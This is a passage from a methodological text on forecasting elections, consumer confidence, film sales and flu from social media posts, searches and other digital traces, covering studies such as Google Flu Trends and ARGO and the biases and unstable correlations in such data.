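The problem is much smaller in a close election. If one candidate's supporters are always 50 percent more likely to post than the other's, a rise in real support from 48 to 50 percent appears as a rise from 58.1 to 60 percent. The posts overstate support by about 10 points, but the change they show is within 0.1 points of the real one. Assuming a constant bias is therefore safer for small changes in opinion than for something that spreads from a few people to most of them.

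Forecasting from trace data also requires participation to stay the same. Törnberg estimates that Democrats had an advantage of roughly 45 points among posts on X in 2020 and that Republicans had a modest lead by 2024, a swing of about 50 points. Most of the swing came from Democrats who still visited but had largely stopped posting, so it would not have shown up in a count of users.

The partisan makeup of X's users also changed. Pew found that 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used X in 2023, whereas Republicans were the more likely users in 2025. Under the same assumptions as before, data from X would have understated the Republican share by 6.5 points in 2023, so a correction based on that year would have more than doubled the error in 2025.

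The direction of survey error can also change. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the rate, and their typical error was 2.6 percentage points. Later surveys were less accurate, and most of the significant errors across all 34 surveys were overestimates.

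### How to test a platform

Nobody can work out ρ from the platform's data alone, because the data include no non-participants for comparison. Testing the platform's data therefore requires outside figures, such as election results, official counts or results from a very good survey.

The forecaster can first calculate how small ρ has to be. If every one of the 21 percent of adults on X stated a view on an evenly split question, their answers would be more accurate than a random sample of 1,000 people only if ρ were below about 0.016. The party example above implies a ρ of 0.061, nearly four times that limit. If only some users post on the topic, f falls and the limit becomes stricter.

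The next step is to calculate ρ for several known outcomes on several dates. State elections are useful because they supply dozens of results at once. Meng proposed using the 2016 values as a starting point for judging polls in 2020. The outcomes should resemble the one being forecast, because a platform's users can be representative on one question but not on another.

If ρ stays below the limit across those tests, the platform's volume is an advantage and the people missing from it hardly matter. If ρ is larger but stable, the forecaster can estimate a correction from past outcomes and check it on a new outcome. If ρ changes sign between tests, as the partisan balance on X did, the forecaster needs a new benchmark each time, usually a survey.

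## What a post, a search or a view measures

Even if every voter used a platform, counting their posts could give a bad forecast. A post about a party may express support, anger or amusement, or just pass on the news. Searches and views are equally ambiguous. People who want to replace surveys with digital trace data tend to treat these records as signs of support, while critics think most of them measure attention.

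### Attention and support

Suppose two parties each have 50 percent in the polls and are each mentioned in 1,000 tweets a day. A newspaper then reports that the leader of one party took bribes. Tweets about that party rise to 4,000 a day, which raises its share of mentions from 50 to 80 percent. Its support falls to 45 percent. The equation that DiGrazia and colleagues fitted to the 2010 House races would raise the party's expected vote by 8 points, even though its support fell by 5.

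Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, counted Twitter mentions of eight German parties in the 12 weeks before the 2013 federal election. A week before the federal vote, the Liberals (FDP) won too few votes to enter Bavaria's state parliament, and people began to speculate that the party would fail nationally too. Mentions of the FDP jumped and stayed high until election day. The party had 76,969 mentions over the 12 weeks, more than the 74,333 for Chancellor Angela Merkel's CDU. But the FDP won only 4.8 percent of the votes cast for the eight parties and dropped out of the national parliament.

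Attention can also grow slowly while support declines. According to the trend lines in the study, the Greens fell from about 14.5 to 10 percent in the polls over those weeks, but their share of hashtags naming a party rose from about 4.5 to 7 percent. (A hashtag is a word that users mark with # to label a post's topic.)

Jungherr and colleagues compared several Twitter measures with the election result. Polls missed by a little over 1 point on average.

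| Estimate of each party's vote | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| Its result in 2009 (without the AfD, which was new) | 3.6 |
| Its share of mentions | 7.4 |
| Its share of hashtags | 9.7 |
| Its share of positive tweets, labelled by hand | 13.1 |
| Its share of positive tweets, estimated by software | 14.8 |
| Its share of hashtags with a plus sign, such as "#cdu+" | 16.8 |

Keeping only positive tweets made the estimates worse, although it ought to have removed the effect of scandals. This was mainly because two parties had enthusiastic online followings, the Pirates and the AfD (a new party opposed to the euro). About 1,000 users posted nearly 25,000 positive hashtags about the AfD, roughly 25 each. The AfD, which won 4.7 percent of the vote, also attracted more negative hashtags than any other party.

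The study has stronger evidence that mentions don't measure political support than that they measure attention. It shows that mentions peaked around events such as the televised leaders' debate, but it doesn't compare them with a separate measure of attention, such as the amount of news coverage. Users' own interests also affect which events they post about, so *The mediation of politics through Twitter* (Jungherr, Schoen and Jürgens, 2016) treats the platform as a mediator of politics rather than a mirror. The evidence about support is limited too, because the polls hardly moved during the 2013 campaign and even a good measure of support would have had little change to match.

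Jungherr and colleagues accept that attention and support may go together where the same parties dominate both online and in elections. This may be why mentions predicted the results of the six established parties well in 2009.

American data from 2008 also fit the attention explanation. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of 0.79 between the share of tweets containing "obama" and Barack Obama's support in the polls. But the share containing "mccain", his opponent's name, also correlated with Obama's support, at 0.74. The researchers suggest that both names became more common when there was election news, most of which was good for Obama.

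### Tweets about jobs and confidence in the economy

O'Connor and colleagues' paper is better known for its results on consumer confidence, which surveys measure by asking people about their finances and the economy. The researchers selected tweets containing "jobs" from about a billion posted in 2008 and 2009. They used a ready-made word list to count the tweets with a positive word and those with a negative word each day, and divided the first count by the second. They averaged this ratio over the previous days or weeks to reduce noise.

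With a 15-day average, the ratio had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's daily index of economic confidence. A 30-day average and the best time lag raised the correlation to 0.79. The ratio's correlation with the University of Michigan's monthly Index of Consumer Sentiment reached 0.64 when the tweets came 50 days before the survey. Sentiment in both the tweets and the surveys fell during 2008 and recovered in early 2009. The paper concluded that tweets could supplement or even replace expensive polls.

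The paper's own results are reason for caution. The words "job" and "economy" had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.07 with the Gallup index, although they concern the same subject as "jobs". Tweets were also no better for forecasting the index than its latest value. Forecasts a month ahead had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual index when they used only tweets, 0.80 when they used only the latest value, and 0.81 when they used both.

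In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different collection of tweets that ran until June 2014. For 2008 and 2009 together, they found a correlation of 0.65 with the Michigan index, almost the same as the original. They then applied the same settings to each year separately.

| Year | Correlation between "jobs" tweets and the Michigan index |
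|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.21 |
| 2009 | 0.66 |
| 2010 | −0.03 |
| 2011 | 0.54 |
| 2012 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 0.28 |
| 2014 (to June) | 0.41 |

Had Twitter's users or habits changed gradually, the correlation should have faded. Instead it came and went from year to year.

Conrad and colleagues also sorted the tweets by content. Only 8 percent were about news or politics, and 28 percent were about someone's own job. Another 27 percent were job advertisements, and 12 percent had nothing to do with employment, such as tweets about Steve Jobs. If the tweets reflected confidence in the economy, the news tweets and the tweets about people's own jobs should have matched the survey best. But over 2008 and 2009, the correlation with the survey was 0.17 for news tweets, −0.23 for tweets about people's own jobs, and 0.71 for advertisements.

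Advertisements could conceivably follow confidence, because employers advertise more when they are hiring. But when the researchers changed the formula, subtracting negative tweets from positive ones and dividing by the total, the correlation fell to −0.24 for advertisements and from 0.65 to 0.00 for all tweets. Nothing in the theory favours one formula over the other.

Conrad and colleagues conclude that the original match was probably a coincidence. Chance can easily produce a high correlation in data like these, because a 30-day average leaves only about 24 separate periods in two years, and any two series that fall and then recover over those years will be correlated. Trying several lags, averages and formulas makes a close match even more likely.

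To reduce this problem, the team counted how often the tweets and the survey moved in the same direction. Unrelated series should do so about half the time. The tweets and the survey matched in 47 percent of daily changes and 52 percent of weekly ones. The monthly figure was 70 percent (16 of 23 changes) when each month began on the 1st, but 61 percent when it began on the 2nd. A coin tossed 23 times would land heads at least 16 times in about 5 percent of trials.

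Some of the same researchers had earlier found that, in data up to 2011, tweets followed survey answers about national business conditions (a correlation of 0.84) more closely than answers about people's own finances (0.39). They suggested that people who write for an audience talk about shared concerns. This explanation was sensible, but the relationship disappeared in later data. Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) tested hypotheses about when tweets and surveys should agree in *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*. According to Conrad and colleagues, that study also found the strongest correlations before 2012.

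A manual check found that software had sorted about three-quarters of the tweets correctly. A current language model would probably do better, and its sorting might reveal a weak relationship among the relevant tweets. That still wouldn't support the original result, which came from unsorted tweets and depended on the formula.

### Where records are more accurate than answers

Trace data are much stronger evidence when the forecaster wants to know about behaviour that a system records directly. News viewing is a good example, because survey respondents forget what they watched and like to appear well informed.

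In November 2019, 39 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had got political news from Fox News in the past week. *Comparing Estimates of News Consumption from Survey and Passively Collected Behavioral Data* (Konitzer, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared this with a panel of about 100,000 people whose televisions recorded what was on, minute by minute. Pew's figure was 3.5 times the panel's figure for any week of 2019, which implies that at most about 11 percent of adults watched Fox News for six minutes in a row in any one week.

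Some of that gap arises because Pew's question also covered people who read Fox's website or saw its clips elsewhere, and the panel did not record streaming. But an earlier comparison found a similar gap for the evening network news in 2000, when surveys overstated the audience by a factor of 3.4. Surveys can also understate media use. Konitzer and colleagues found that people underreported their total time on social media, while overreporting the news they got there.

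Most comparisons of survey answers with digital logs treat the log as the truth. *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2024) avoided that assumption. It studied German smartphone users from a commercial panel who had agreed to let an app record which apps and websites they used. The study covered phone calls, text messages, photos, social media and web browsing. It measured each activity in up to five ways: two survey scales for how often people did it, a survey question about how long they spent on it, and the number and total length of the logged uses over 30 days.

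The researchers divided each measurement into three parts:

measurement = real activity + effect of the method + random error

The same people reported several activities by more than one method, so the model could estimate how much the method and the real activity each contributed to their answers. Someone who always picks high numbers might give high answers about calls, photos and browsing on one scale, and the model would attribute that pattern to the method. If the person scored high on photos by every method, the model would attribute that pattern to real activity.

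The survey answers and the logs correlated very weakly. The logs were often, but not always, the better measure, and neither was close to perfect. A log misses use on a second device or while the participant has paused the tracker. It also records that an app was open, but not what the person did in it. Researchers also have to decide which apps count as "social media", which can add further errors.

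### Searches on subjects people hide

People usually search alone, so their searches can reveal what they would hide from an interviewer. In a large survey, only about 20 percent of Americans admitted watching a pornographic film in the past year, yet more searches contain "porn" than "weather". In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) used this candour to study the 2008 presidential election. For each part of the country, he calculated the share of Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that contained a slur for Black people. He left out later searches because dislike of Obama might have caused some of them.

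People search for a word for many reasons, but an area's average search rate can still be informative. The most common search containing "God" was for a video game, *God of War*, yet the share of searches containing "God" accounted for 65 percent of the variation in belief in God between states. A state's search rate for the slur correlated at 0.6 with the share of its white residents who told a survey that they supported a ban on interracial marriage. Some of the mismatch came from the survey's small samples, which included only eight white people in Wyoming.

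Stephens-Davidowitz then compared Obama's 2008 vote with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004. In an example quoted by The American Prospect, Kerry had won about 50 percent in both Denver and Wheeling, West Virginia. Given the national swing to the Democrats, Obama should have won about 57 percent in both. He did so in Denver, where searches for the slur were rare, but won less than 48 percent in Wheeling, where they were common. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that racial hostility reduced Obama's national vote share by 4.2 percentage points, 1.5 to 3 times the estimates from surveys.

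The journalist Nate Cohn argued in *How Many Votes Did Racism Cost Obama?* (The New Republic) that older regional trends explained much of this pattern. Democrats had been losing ground in Appalachia for years, and western states tended to turn against whichever party held the White House. Relative to the country, Wheeling's county moved towards the Republicans by an average of 4.9 points per election from 1992 to 2004, and by 5.0 points in 2008. Cohn granted that Wheeling was an exception and that most of Appalachia moved further against Obama than against earlier Democrats.

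Stephens-Davidowitz replied in The New Republic's *Yes, Racism Cost Obama Four Million Votes*, citing polls in which white voters in areas with many such searches were less willing to support Obama than to support Hillary Clinton or John Edwards. He added that Democrats running for the House had not lost ground in those areas, and that his result held when he controlled for long-term trends. Cohn answered in The New Republic's *Long-Term Trends, Not Racism, Cost Obama Millions of Votes* that Clinton and Edwards had an unusual appeal in the South, so polls about them did not show how a white northern liberal would have done. He also saw little correlation between the searches and the vote outside Appalachia and the West.

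There is good evidence that racial hostility lost Obama some votes, and Cohn accepted that this was almost certain. The 4.2-point figure is less secure, because it depends on using the areas with the fewest such searches to estimate how Obama would have done without any hostility. If he did well in the West for other reasons, the figure is too high. The searches could therefore be a good measure of hostility even if the estimate of its effect on the vote is wrong.

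The searches would also have been hard to use in a forecast. The data existed before November 2008, but no major party had ever nominated a Black candidate for president, so a forecaster couldn't have known how to convert searches into votes. By 2012 forecasters no longer needed to make that conversion, because Obama's 2008 result already reflected any votes he had lost to hostility. For the same reason, the searches had no relationship with the change in his vote between the two elections.

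### Acts close to the outcome

Purchase records directly measure part of total sales, but no digital trace records how someone votes in a secret ballot. Some traces are more closely related to voting than others. Few people register to vote or look up their polling place unless they are thinking of voting, and Stephens-Davidowitz notes that researchers have used Google searches to predict turnout. But many people like or share posts about candidates they will never vote for.

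The difference depends on how much more common an act is among people who go on to do the thing in question. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who see an advertisement for a game will buy it. If 60 percent of future buyers like the advertisement and 30 percent of everyone else does, 12 buyers and 24 others will like it. The chance that someone who likes it will buy the game is

12 / (12 + 24) = 33 percent

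Now suppose half of the buyers enter their card details on the game's website before the sale, along with 2 percent of the others. The chance for someone who does so is

10 / (10 + 1.6) = 86 percent

Counts of acts that take money or effort are also less influenced by a few enthusiasts, because one person can like fifty posts a day but can register to vote only once. And payments are more expensive to fake than likes.

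Few studies directly compare online acts that take more effort with those that take less. The closest evidence is a study by Smith and Gustafson, which Conrad and colleagues describe. It found that adding views of candidates' Wikipedia pages to a model of about 100 US Senate races significantly improved the predictions, even though the model already included polls, incumbency and the economy. Looking up a candidate takes more effort than liking a post and may show that someone is deciding how to vote. But scandals also send people to Wikipedia, so page views still reflect attention as well as support.

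Acts close to the outcome often involve fewer people. Most voters never donate to a campaign, and those who do may differ from the rest. Counting donations instead of likes may therefore reduce measurement error but increase representation error. An act can also be close to one outcome but not to another. A search for a polling place is good evidence that someone will vote, but it doesn't show which party they will choose.

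Shares meant as mockery are harder to interpret. Suppose a candidate posts an awkward video and 100,000 people share it, 70,000 of them to make fun of it. Counting every share as support would greatly overstate the candidate's popularity. Software that looks for positive words may make the same mistake, because a sarcastic post can call the candidate a genius. The problem is realistic, since Jungherr reported in a talk that shared videos and satirical images produced most of the activity around major controversies (summarized in Bruns, 2013, *What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?*).

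A good language model could recognize most of the mockery, but subtracting 70,000 hostile shares from 30,000 friendly ones wouldn't yield a forecast. Many of the people mocking the video probably opposed the candidate already, so their shares may not reflect any lost votes. Those shares also expose the video to people who might like it. The effort behind a post isn't a reliable measure of support either, because spending a weekend editing a parody takes far more work than pressing a like button but doesn't indicate a vote for the candidate.

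The forecaster would learn more from what people did next. If donations and volunteer sign-ups rose in the places where the video spread most, it probably helped the campaign, but if donations to the opponent rose there instead, it probably hurt. Even this evidence would mostly concern committed supporters, so the forecaster would still need to survey undecided voters to learn about them.

### How to test a new signal

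Suppose a forecaster wants to predict votes from the number of people who follow each party's video channel. Jungherr and colleagues recommend writing down what the signal is supposed to measure, why it should do so, and what else it might measure. The forecaster then has to test whether follows move with established measures of support, such as polls (convergent validity), and whether they are distinguishable from measures of other things, such as attention (discriminant validity). Most of the studies that Jungherr and colleagues reviewed tested only convergent validity.

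Scandals help distinguish attention from support because they should raise the first and lower the second. If follows of a party's account rise after bad news while its poll numbers fall, the follows mainly measure attention. A popular policy announcement is a poor test because it should increase both attention and support.

The forecaster can also repeat the analysis on data where it should find no relationship. Job advertisements served as this test in the consumer-confidence study, and they matched the survey better than people's comments about the economy did. House elections served the same purpose in the study of racial hostility, because a general turn against Democrats should have hurt the party's House candidates too. The forecaster should then make small changes to the dates, keywords and formula, since a real relationship should survive most of them.

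The most direct test is to survey the people who left the traces. Conrad and colleagues propose surveying users who have posted about a topic and asking a representative sample of the population the same questions. For the video channels, this would show how many followers intend to vote for the party and how they differ from other voters. If 85 percent of one party's followers plan to vote for it but only 40 percent of another's do, the forecaster needs a separate conversion from followers to votes for each party.

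Finally, the signal has to keep working after the study that found it. An early match can be temporary, as it was for Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches. The "jobs" tweets would have failed this test in 2010, the first year after the original study, when their correlation with the survey was −0.03.

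## Forecasting sales, unemployment and illness from online activity

Online activity is more likely to predict film sales, unemployment or flu than election results. It is more directly related to these outcomes, because people with a fever look up fevers and people who have lost their jobs look up how to claim benefits. The outcomes are also measured more often. The US government publishes flu levels and new benefit claims every week, so two years of data provide 104 results for building and checking a model, whereas presidential elections happen only every four years. Each official figure comes out within weeks, so a forecaster soon finds out when a model has gone wrong.

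Digital traces are also less likely to improve a forecast when official figures are published often. Flu levels and benefit claims usually change little from one week to the next, so last week's figure is a good estimate of this week's. Traces are useful only if they improve on that estimate and keep doing so after the study that introduced them.

### Film openings

People often see a film out of curiosity, so online attention may predict ticket sales even though it is a poor measure of political support. In *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, Asur and Huberman (2010) collected 2.89 million tweets about 24 films that went on wide release between November 2009 and February 2010. They calculated how many tweets per hour mentioned each film in the week before its release.

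This tweet rate separated hits from flops. *Transylmania* had 2.75 tweets an hour and took $263,941 in its opening weekend, a record low for a film showing in more than 1,000 cinemas. *New Moon*, from the *Twilight* series, had 1,366 tweets an hour and took $142 million. Asur and Huberman then compared tweets with the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market for trading shares in films. They scored each model by adjusted R-squared, which deducts a little for every extra predictor.

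| What the model used | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Average tweet rate in the week before release | 0.80 |
| Tweet rate on each of the seven days | 0.93 |
| Daily tweet rates and number of cinemas | 0.973 |
| Exchange prices and number of cinemas | 0.965 |

Predictions from tweets were better than the market's by only 0.008, and Asur and Huberman scored the models on the same 24 films they had used to fit them. For the best model, they had to estimate nine parameters from those films.

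The high R-squared is also due in large part to the huge range of revenues. If opening revenues had a standard deviation of $30 million, an adjusted R-squared of 0.973 would still leave a typical error of about $5 million, many times what *Transylmania* earned. Among the biggest films, the tweet rate was a rough guide to revenue. *Avatar* had 11 percent fewer tweets an hour than *New Moon* but earned 46 percent less.

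Asur and Huberman don't report how well the number of cinemas predicts revenue by itself, which is the natural baseline. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review of such research, describes another study in which the number of cinemas predicted revenue with an R-squared of 0.68, and adding data from films' fan pages raised it substantially, to 0.88. The review also describes a study of blog posts that reached only 0.29, so the result depends heavily on which trace the forecaster uses.

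The tone of tweets became useful once people had seen the films. For the second weekend, adding the ratio of positive to negative tweets to the average tweet rate raised the adjusted R-squared from 0.79 to 0.92. After *The Blind Side* opened, its ratio rose from 5.0 to 9.7, and its takings grew from $34 million to $40 million in the second weekend. But by then a forecaster would know each film's first-weekend takings, which none of the second-weekend models included.

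### Searches compared with simple baselines

Researchers at Yahoo compared search-based forecasts with baselines, which the film study had not done. They used search volume to forecast films' opening revenue, video games' first-month sales and songs' positions on the Billboard Hot 100, usually days or weeks ahead. *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) reports that searches predicted all three outcomes, but models built from other public data often predicted them better. Combining search data with the other data generally improved the forecasts modestly.

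Goel still sees a use for search data, because it is cheap, immediate and available on almost any subject. For example, it could help forecast sales of an entirely new game, which, unlike a sequel, has no earlier game's sales to use as a baseline.

Choi and Varian (2011), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, tested searches on official economic figures. Google Trends reports searches in a category as a share of all searches in an area. For American sales of motor vehicles and parts, the baseline used the previous month's sales and those of the same month a year earlier:

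y(t) = a + b₁ × y(t − 1) + b₁₂ × y(t − 12) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of sales in month t, a is a constant and e(t) is the error. The second model added searches about trucks and SUVs, S(t), and about car insurance, I(t):

y(t) = a + b₁ × y(t − 1) + b₁₂ × y(t − 12) + c₁ × S(t) + c₂ × I(t) + e(t)

The searches came from the first full week of the month, so the estimate was ready 4 to 6 weeks before the official figure. Choi and Varian predicted each figure by fitting the model to earlier data. They did the same for weekly unemployment claims, with the previous week's claims as the baseline, and for monthly consumer confidence in Australia.

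| Outcome | Period | Baseline MAE (%) | MAE with searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle and parts sales | Whole test | 6.34 | 5.66 |
| US vehicle and parts sales | Recession of 2007–2009 | 8.86 | 6.96 |
| New US unemployment claims | Whole test | 3.37 | 3.68 |
| New US unemployment claims | Recession of 2007–2009 | 3.98 | 3.44 |
| Australian consumer confidence | Whole test | 3.63 | 3.29 |

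Choi and Varian conclude that models that include relevant search data tend to be 5 to 20 percent more accurate than models that don't. For unemployment claims, adding search data made the forecasts worse over the whole test but improved them during the recession. Choi and Varian suggest that search data helps most at turning points, when the previous week's figure is a poor guide. It reduced the error at all four turning points they examined, by 22, 12, 1 and 3 percent.

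That explanation is plausible, because people may start searching for benefits before official claims reflect the change. But Choi and Varian identified the turning points by looking back at the data. A forecaster wouldn't know when the next one was coming, so they would have to use search data in ordinary weeks too, when it can add error.

The reported gain for car sales may also be too high. Choi and Varian picked the two search categories after "a little experimentation" to see how well they fitted data that included the months later used for testing. Software picked searches about crime and justice to predict Australian consumer confidence. Choi and Varian couldn't explain that link and said there was no way to know whether it would last.

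Coupé (2018), in *Replicating “Predicting the present with Google trends”*, checked whether the car-sales result lasted. He got exactly the same numbers with the original data and code, then downloaded fresh data and extended the period to 2017.

| Country and period | Adjusted R² without searches | Adjusted R² with searches |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004 to mid-2011 | 0.714 | 0.783 |
| United States, 2004 to mid-2017 | 0.847 | 0.864 |
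| New Zealand, 2004 to mid-2011 | 0.482 | 0.528 |
| New Zealand, 2004 to mid-2017 | 0.767 | 0.772 |

Part of the decline came from the baseline model, which fitted the longer period better and left less for searches to explain. But searches also explained a smaller share of what was left, about 11 percent in the longer American period compared with 24 percent in the shorter one. Coupé measured only how well the models fitted known data, so these results don't show how forecasts would have changed. He expected the original finding to hold in some places and periods but not all.

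European results support that expectation. *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe* found that search data improved unemployment nowcasts in three of four countries (Portugal, France and Italy), but the gain sometimes varied greatly with the test period. It found little evidence that search data improved predictions of car sales, although in the United States the data had helped more clearly with car sales than with unemployment.

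### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu-like illness from searches. The CDC already published the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google could estimate the same percentage with a delay of about a day.

The developers started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States. For each one, they tested how closely its weekly share of all searches matched the CDC's figures in nine regions between 2003 and 2007. They ranked the searches by the strength of the match and found that adding together the top 45 gave the best results. The final model was

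log(V/(1 − V)) = α × log(Q/(1 − Q)) + error

where V is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 terms, and α is a number estimated from past data. It had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures from the years used to build it, and 0.97 over 42 later weeks. The developers warned that alarming news could distort the estimates and said the system was not meant to replace reports from doctors.

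The model's first unusual test came in 2009, with a new flu strain, H1N1. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of only 0.29 between the model's estimates and recorded flu-like illness during the first wave, from March to August. Over the whole pandemic, the model underestimated the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness by an average of 1.4 percentage points. About 42 percent of its search volume concerned complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", and people searched for those less often than their earlier behaviour had suggested.

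Google updated the model in September 2009, using about 160 terms more directly about flu. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the new version and the CDC's figures for the first wave, but Google had used data from that wave to build it. The second wave was a better test, since most of it came after the update. The new model's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one. The old model still had a correlation of 0.92 because it followed the rise and fall of the outbreak, even though it badly underestimated its size.

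The updated model then began to overestimate flu levels, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. They exceeded the official level by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season and were more than double the CDC's figure the following winter. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the model also put that winter's peak three weeks too late.

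A simple baseline would have done better. Goel had pointed out in 2009 that simple statistical models often matched or beat flu forecasts based on searches. A later comparison measured the difference on weeks not used to fit the models.

| Evidence used to estimate current flu-like illness | MAE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Delayed CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
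| Flu Trends, delayed CDC figures and the seasonal pattern | 0.232 |

Even three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates than Flu Trends. Search data was therefore a poor replacement for official data, but adding it to the official data reduced the error by about a quarter.

### ARGO, a model that refits every week

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model around that combination. ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", estimates the current flu level from the past year's official figures and this week's searches:

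y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ × y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ × Xᵢ(t) + e(t)

The first sum covers the previous 52 weeks of flu levels, and the second covers 100 search terms. Here y(t) is the CDC's percentage after the same log transformation that Flu Trends used, and Xᵢ(t) is the logarithm of the search volume for term i.

Each week, ARGO re-estimates all its weights from the latest 104 weeks of data, so the weights can change when people change how they search. Flu Trends, by contrast, went for long periods without refitting. Because ARGO has more predictors than weeks of data, the researchers used regularization, as Beauchamp did with tweets. On average, the model kept only 14 of the 100 search terms.

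Yang and colleagues compared ARGO with Flu Trends, with a model that used the previous three weeks of official data, and with a baseline that repeated last week's figure. Their table gives errors relative to the baseline, but the mean absolute errors below are in percentage points.

| Period | Last week's figure | Previous three weeks | Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
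| 2010–11 season | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 2011–12 season | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 2012–13 season | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.63 | 0.21 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Over the whole period, ARGO's error was about 35 percent smaller than the baseline's. It also beat the baseline in every season, so the improvement did not come from one exceptional year alone. In 2012–13 a surge in searches caused errors in both ARGO and Flu Trends, but ARGO missed the timing of the peak by only one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends.

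These were retrospective estimates, although the model used only official data from before each estimate. The researchers repeated the test with the CDC's first published figures, which the agency often revises later, and the accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the three-week model doesn't show how much the searches contributed, because ARGO also used a full year of official figures.

*Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* later extended ARGO by grouping related search terms, and reported better estimates than earlier versions. It tested the estimates for US states on data up to March 2020. These results suggest the method could still be useful years after the original study, but the state tests excluded the weeks affected by COVID-19, when both illness and searching changed abruptly.

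### Why the relations change

Some correlations fail because they were coincidences. If each of 50 million unrelated search terms has a one-in-a-million chance of closely matching past flu levels, about 50 will match by luck. Other terms match because they follow the seasons, as flu does. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best matches for flu, but the developers left it out of the model. Testing on another winter doesn't expose such terms, because the basketball season returns every winter. The 2009 pandemic began in spring, so it was the first real test of whether the model tracked flu itself or only the time of year.

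ARGO's candidate search terms for 2009 also included "basketball standings", but the model often gave such terms a weight of zero. Refitting can therefore remove some coincidental correlations, but only after there are enough new data to detect them.

Changes to a platform can also alter what people search for. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms. Someone with a cold might type "cough", see flu among the suggestions and look up flu treatments, so searches about flu would increase even if the number of people with flu stayed the same. Searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the errors in Flu Trends, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

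News coverage has a similar effect, because healthy people search when they are worried. Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks in April and May 2009 from their accuracy figures because media attention was intense. A health official would have had to use the estimates in those weeks, so the published figures probably overstate how accurate the models would have been in practice. Forecasters can look for terms that follow the news more closely than the disease. *Learning from pandemics*, a 2026 study of flu and COVID-19, ranks search terms by their correlation with both cases and media mentions. But short bursts of news can't easily explain why Flu Trends overestimated flu for two years.

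Manipulation is a greater danger when someone can profit from a misleading signal. A film studio could pay for tweets before a release, much as organized accounts promoted a candidate in Romania. Automated accounts, such as the Reddit bots that *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* identified in 2025, can produce huge amounts of activity. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) examines a newer technique, writing web pages so that chatbots will recommend a product. If such a campaign doubles searches for a product but raises sales by only a tenth, a model trained on earlier products will overestimate its sales.

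Forecasters can also lose access to the data. Google never published the 45 search terms in its original flu model, so outsiders couldn't reproduce it exactly. In 2015 the company announced the end of Flu Trends and offered the raw data only to selected research teams. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, which made studies like the one on films more expensive to repeat.

Google Trends is based on a sample of searches, so its figures vary with the date of download. In *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, Varian quotes the economist Simon van Norden's objection that even the values for past dates change. A researcher who tests a model on today's download may therefore be using numbers that a forecaster would not have had at the time. *Big Data and Fake Forecasts* advises economic forecasters to find out how serious these problems are before using such models in practice.

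Some recent changes have reduced access, but others have improved it. *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) preserves a year of Google's real-time search trends. It also lists an official tool for retrieving Trends data, which Google introduced as an early test version in July 2025. Better access makes new models easier to test, but researchers still can't recover past data that nobody saved.

Chatbots may cause a larger change by replacing some searches. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of American adults said they used AI to find information at least some of the time. It also cites a survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39 percent of whom used AI for tasks such as finding products.

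*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) offers more direct evidence from households' web traffic. After households started using ChatGPT, their use of conventional search engines rose in the first weeks and later declined. The decline came sooner among households that adopted ChatGPT later. A correction to search data based on the first weeks would therefore go in the wrong direction afterwards. The effect of access to ChatGPT's own search feature also depended on how much a household had searched before, so a single correction would not suit all households.

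A uniform decline in searching would do little harm to a model based on Google Trends, because Trends reports shares of searches. The problem arises when some topics decline faster than others. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 searches concern flu. If flu searches then fall by 40 percent because people ask a chatbot about symptoms, and all other searches fall by 20 percent, the share drops from 1 percent to

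600 / (600 + 79,200) = 0.75 percent

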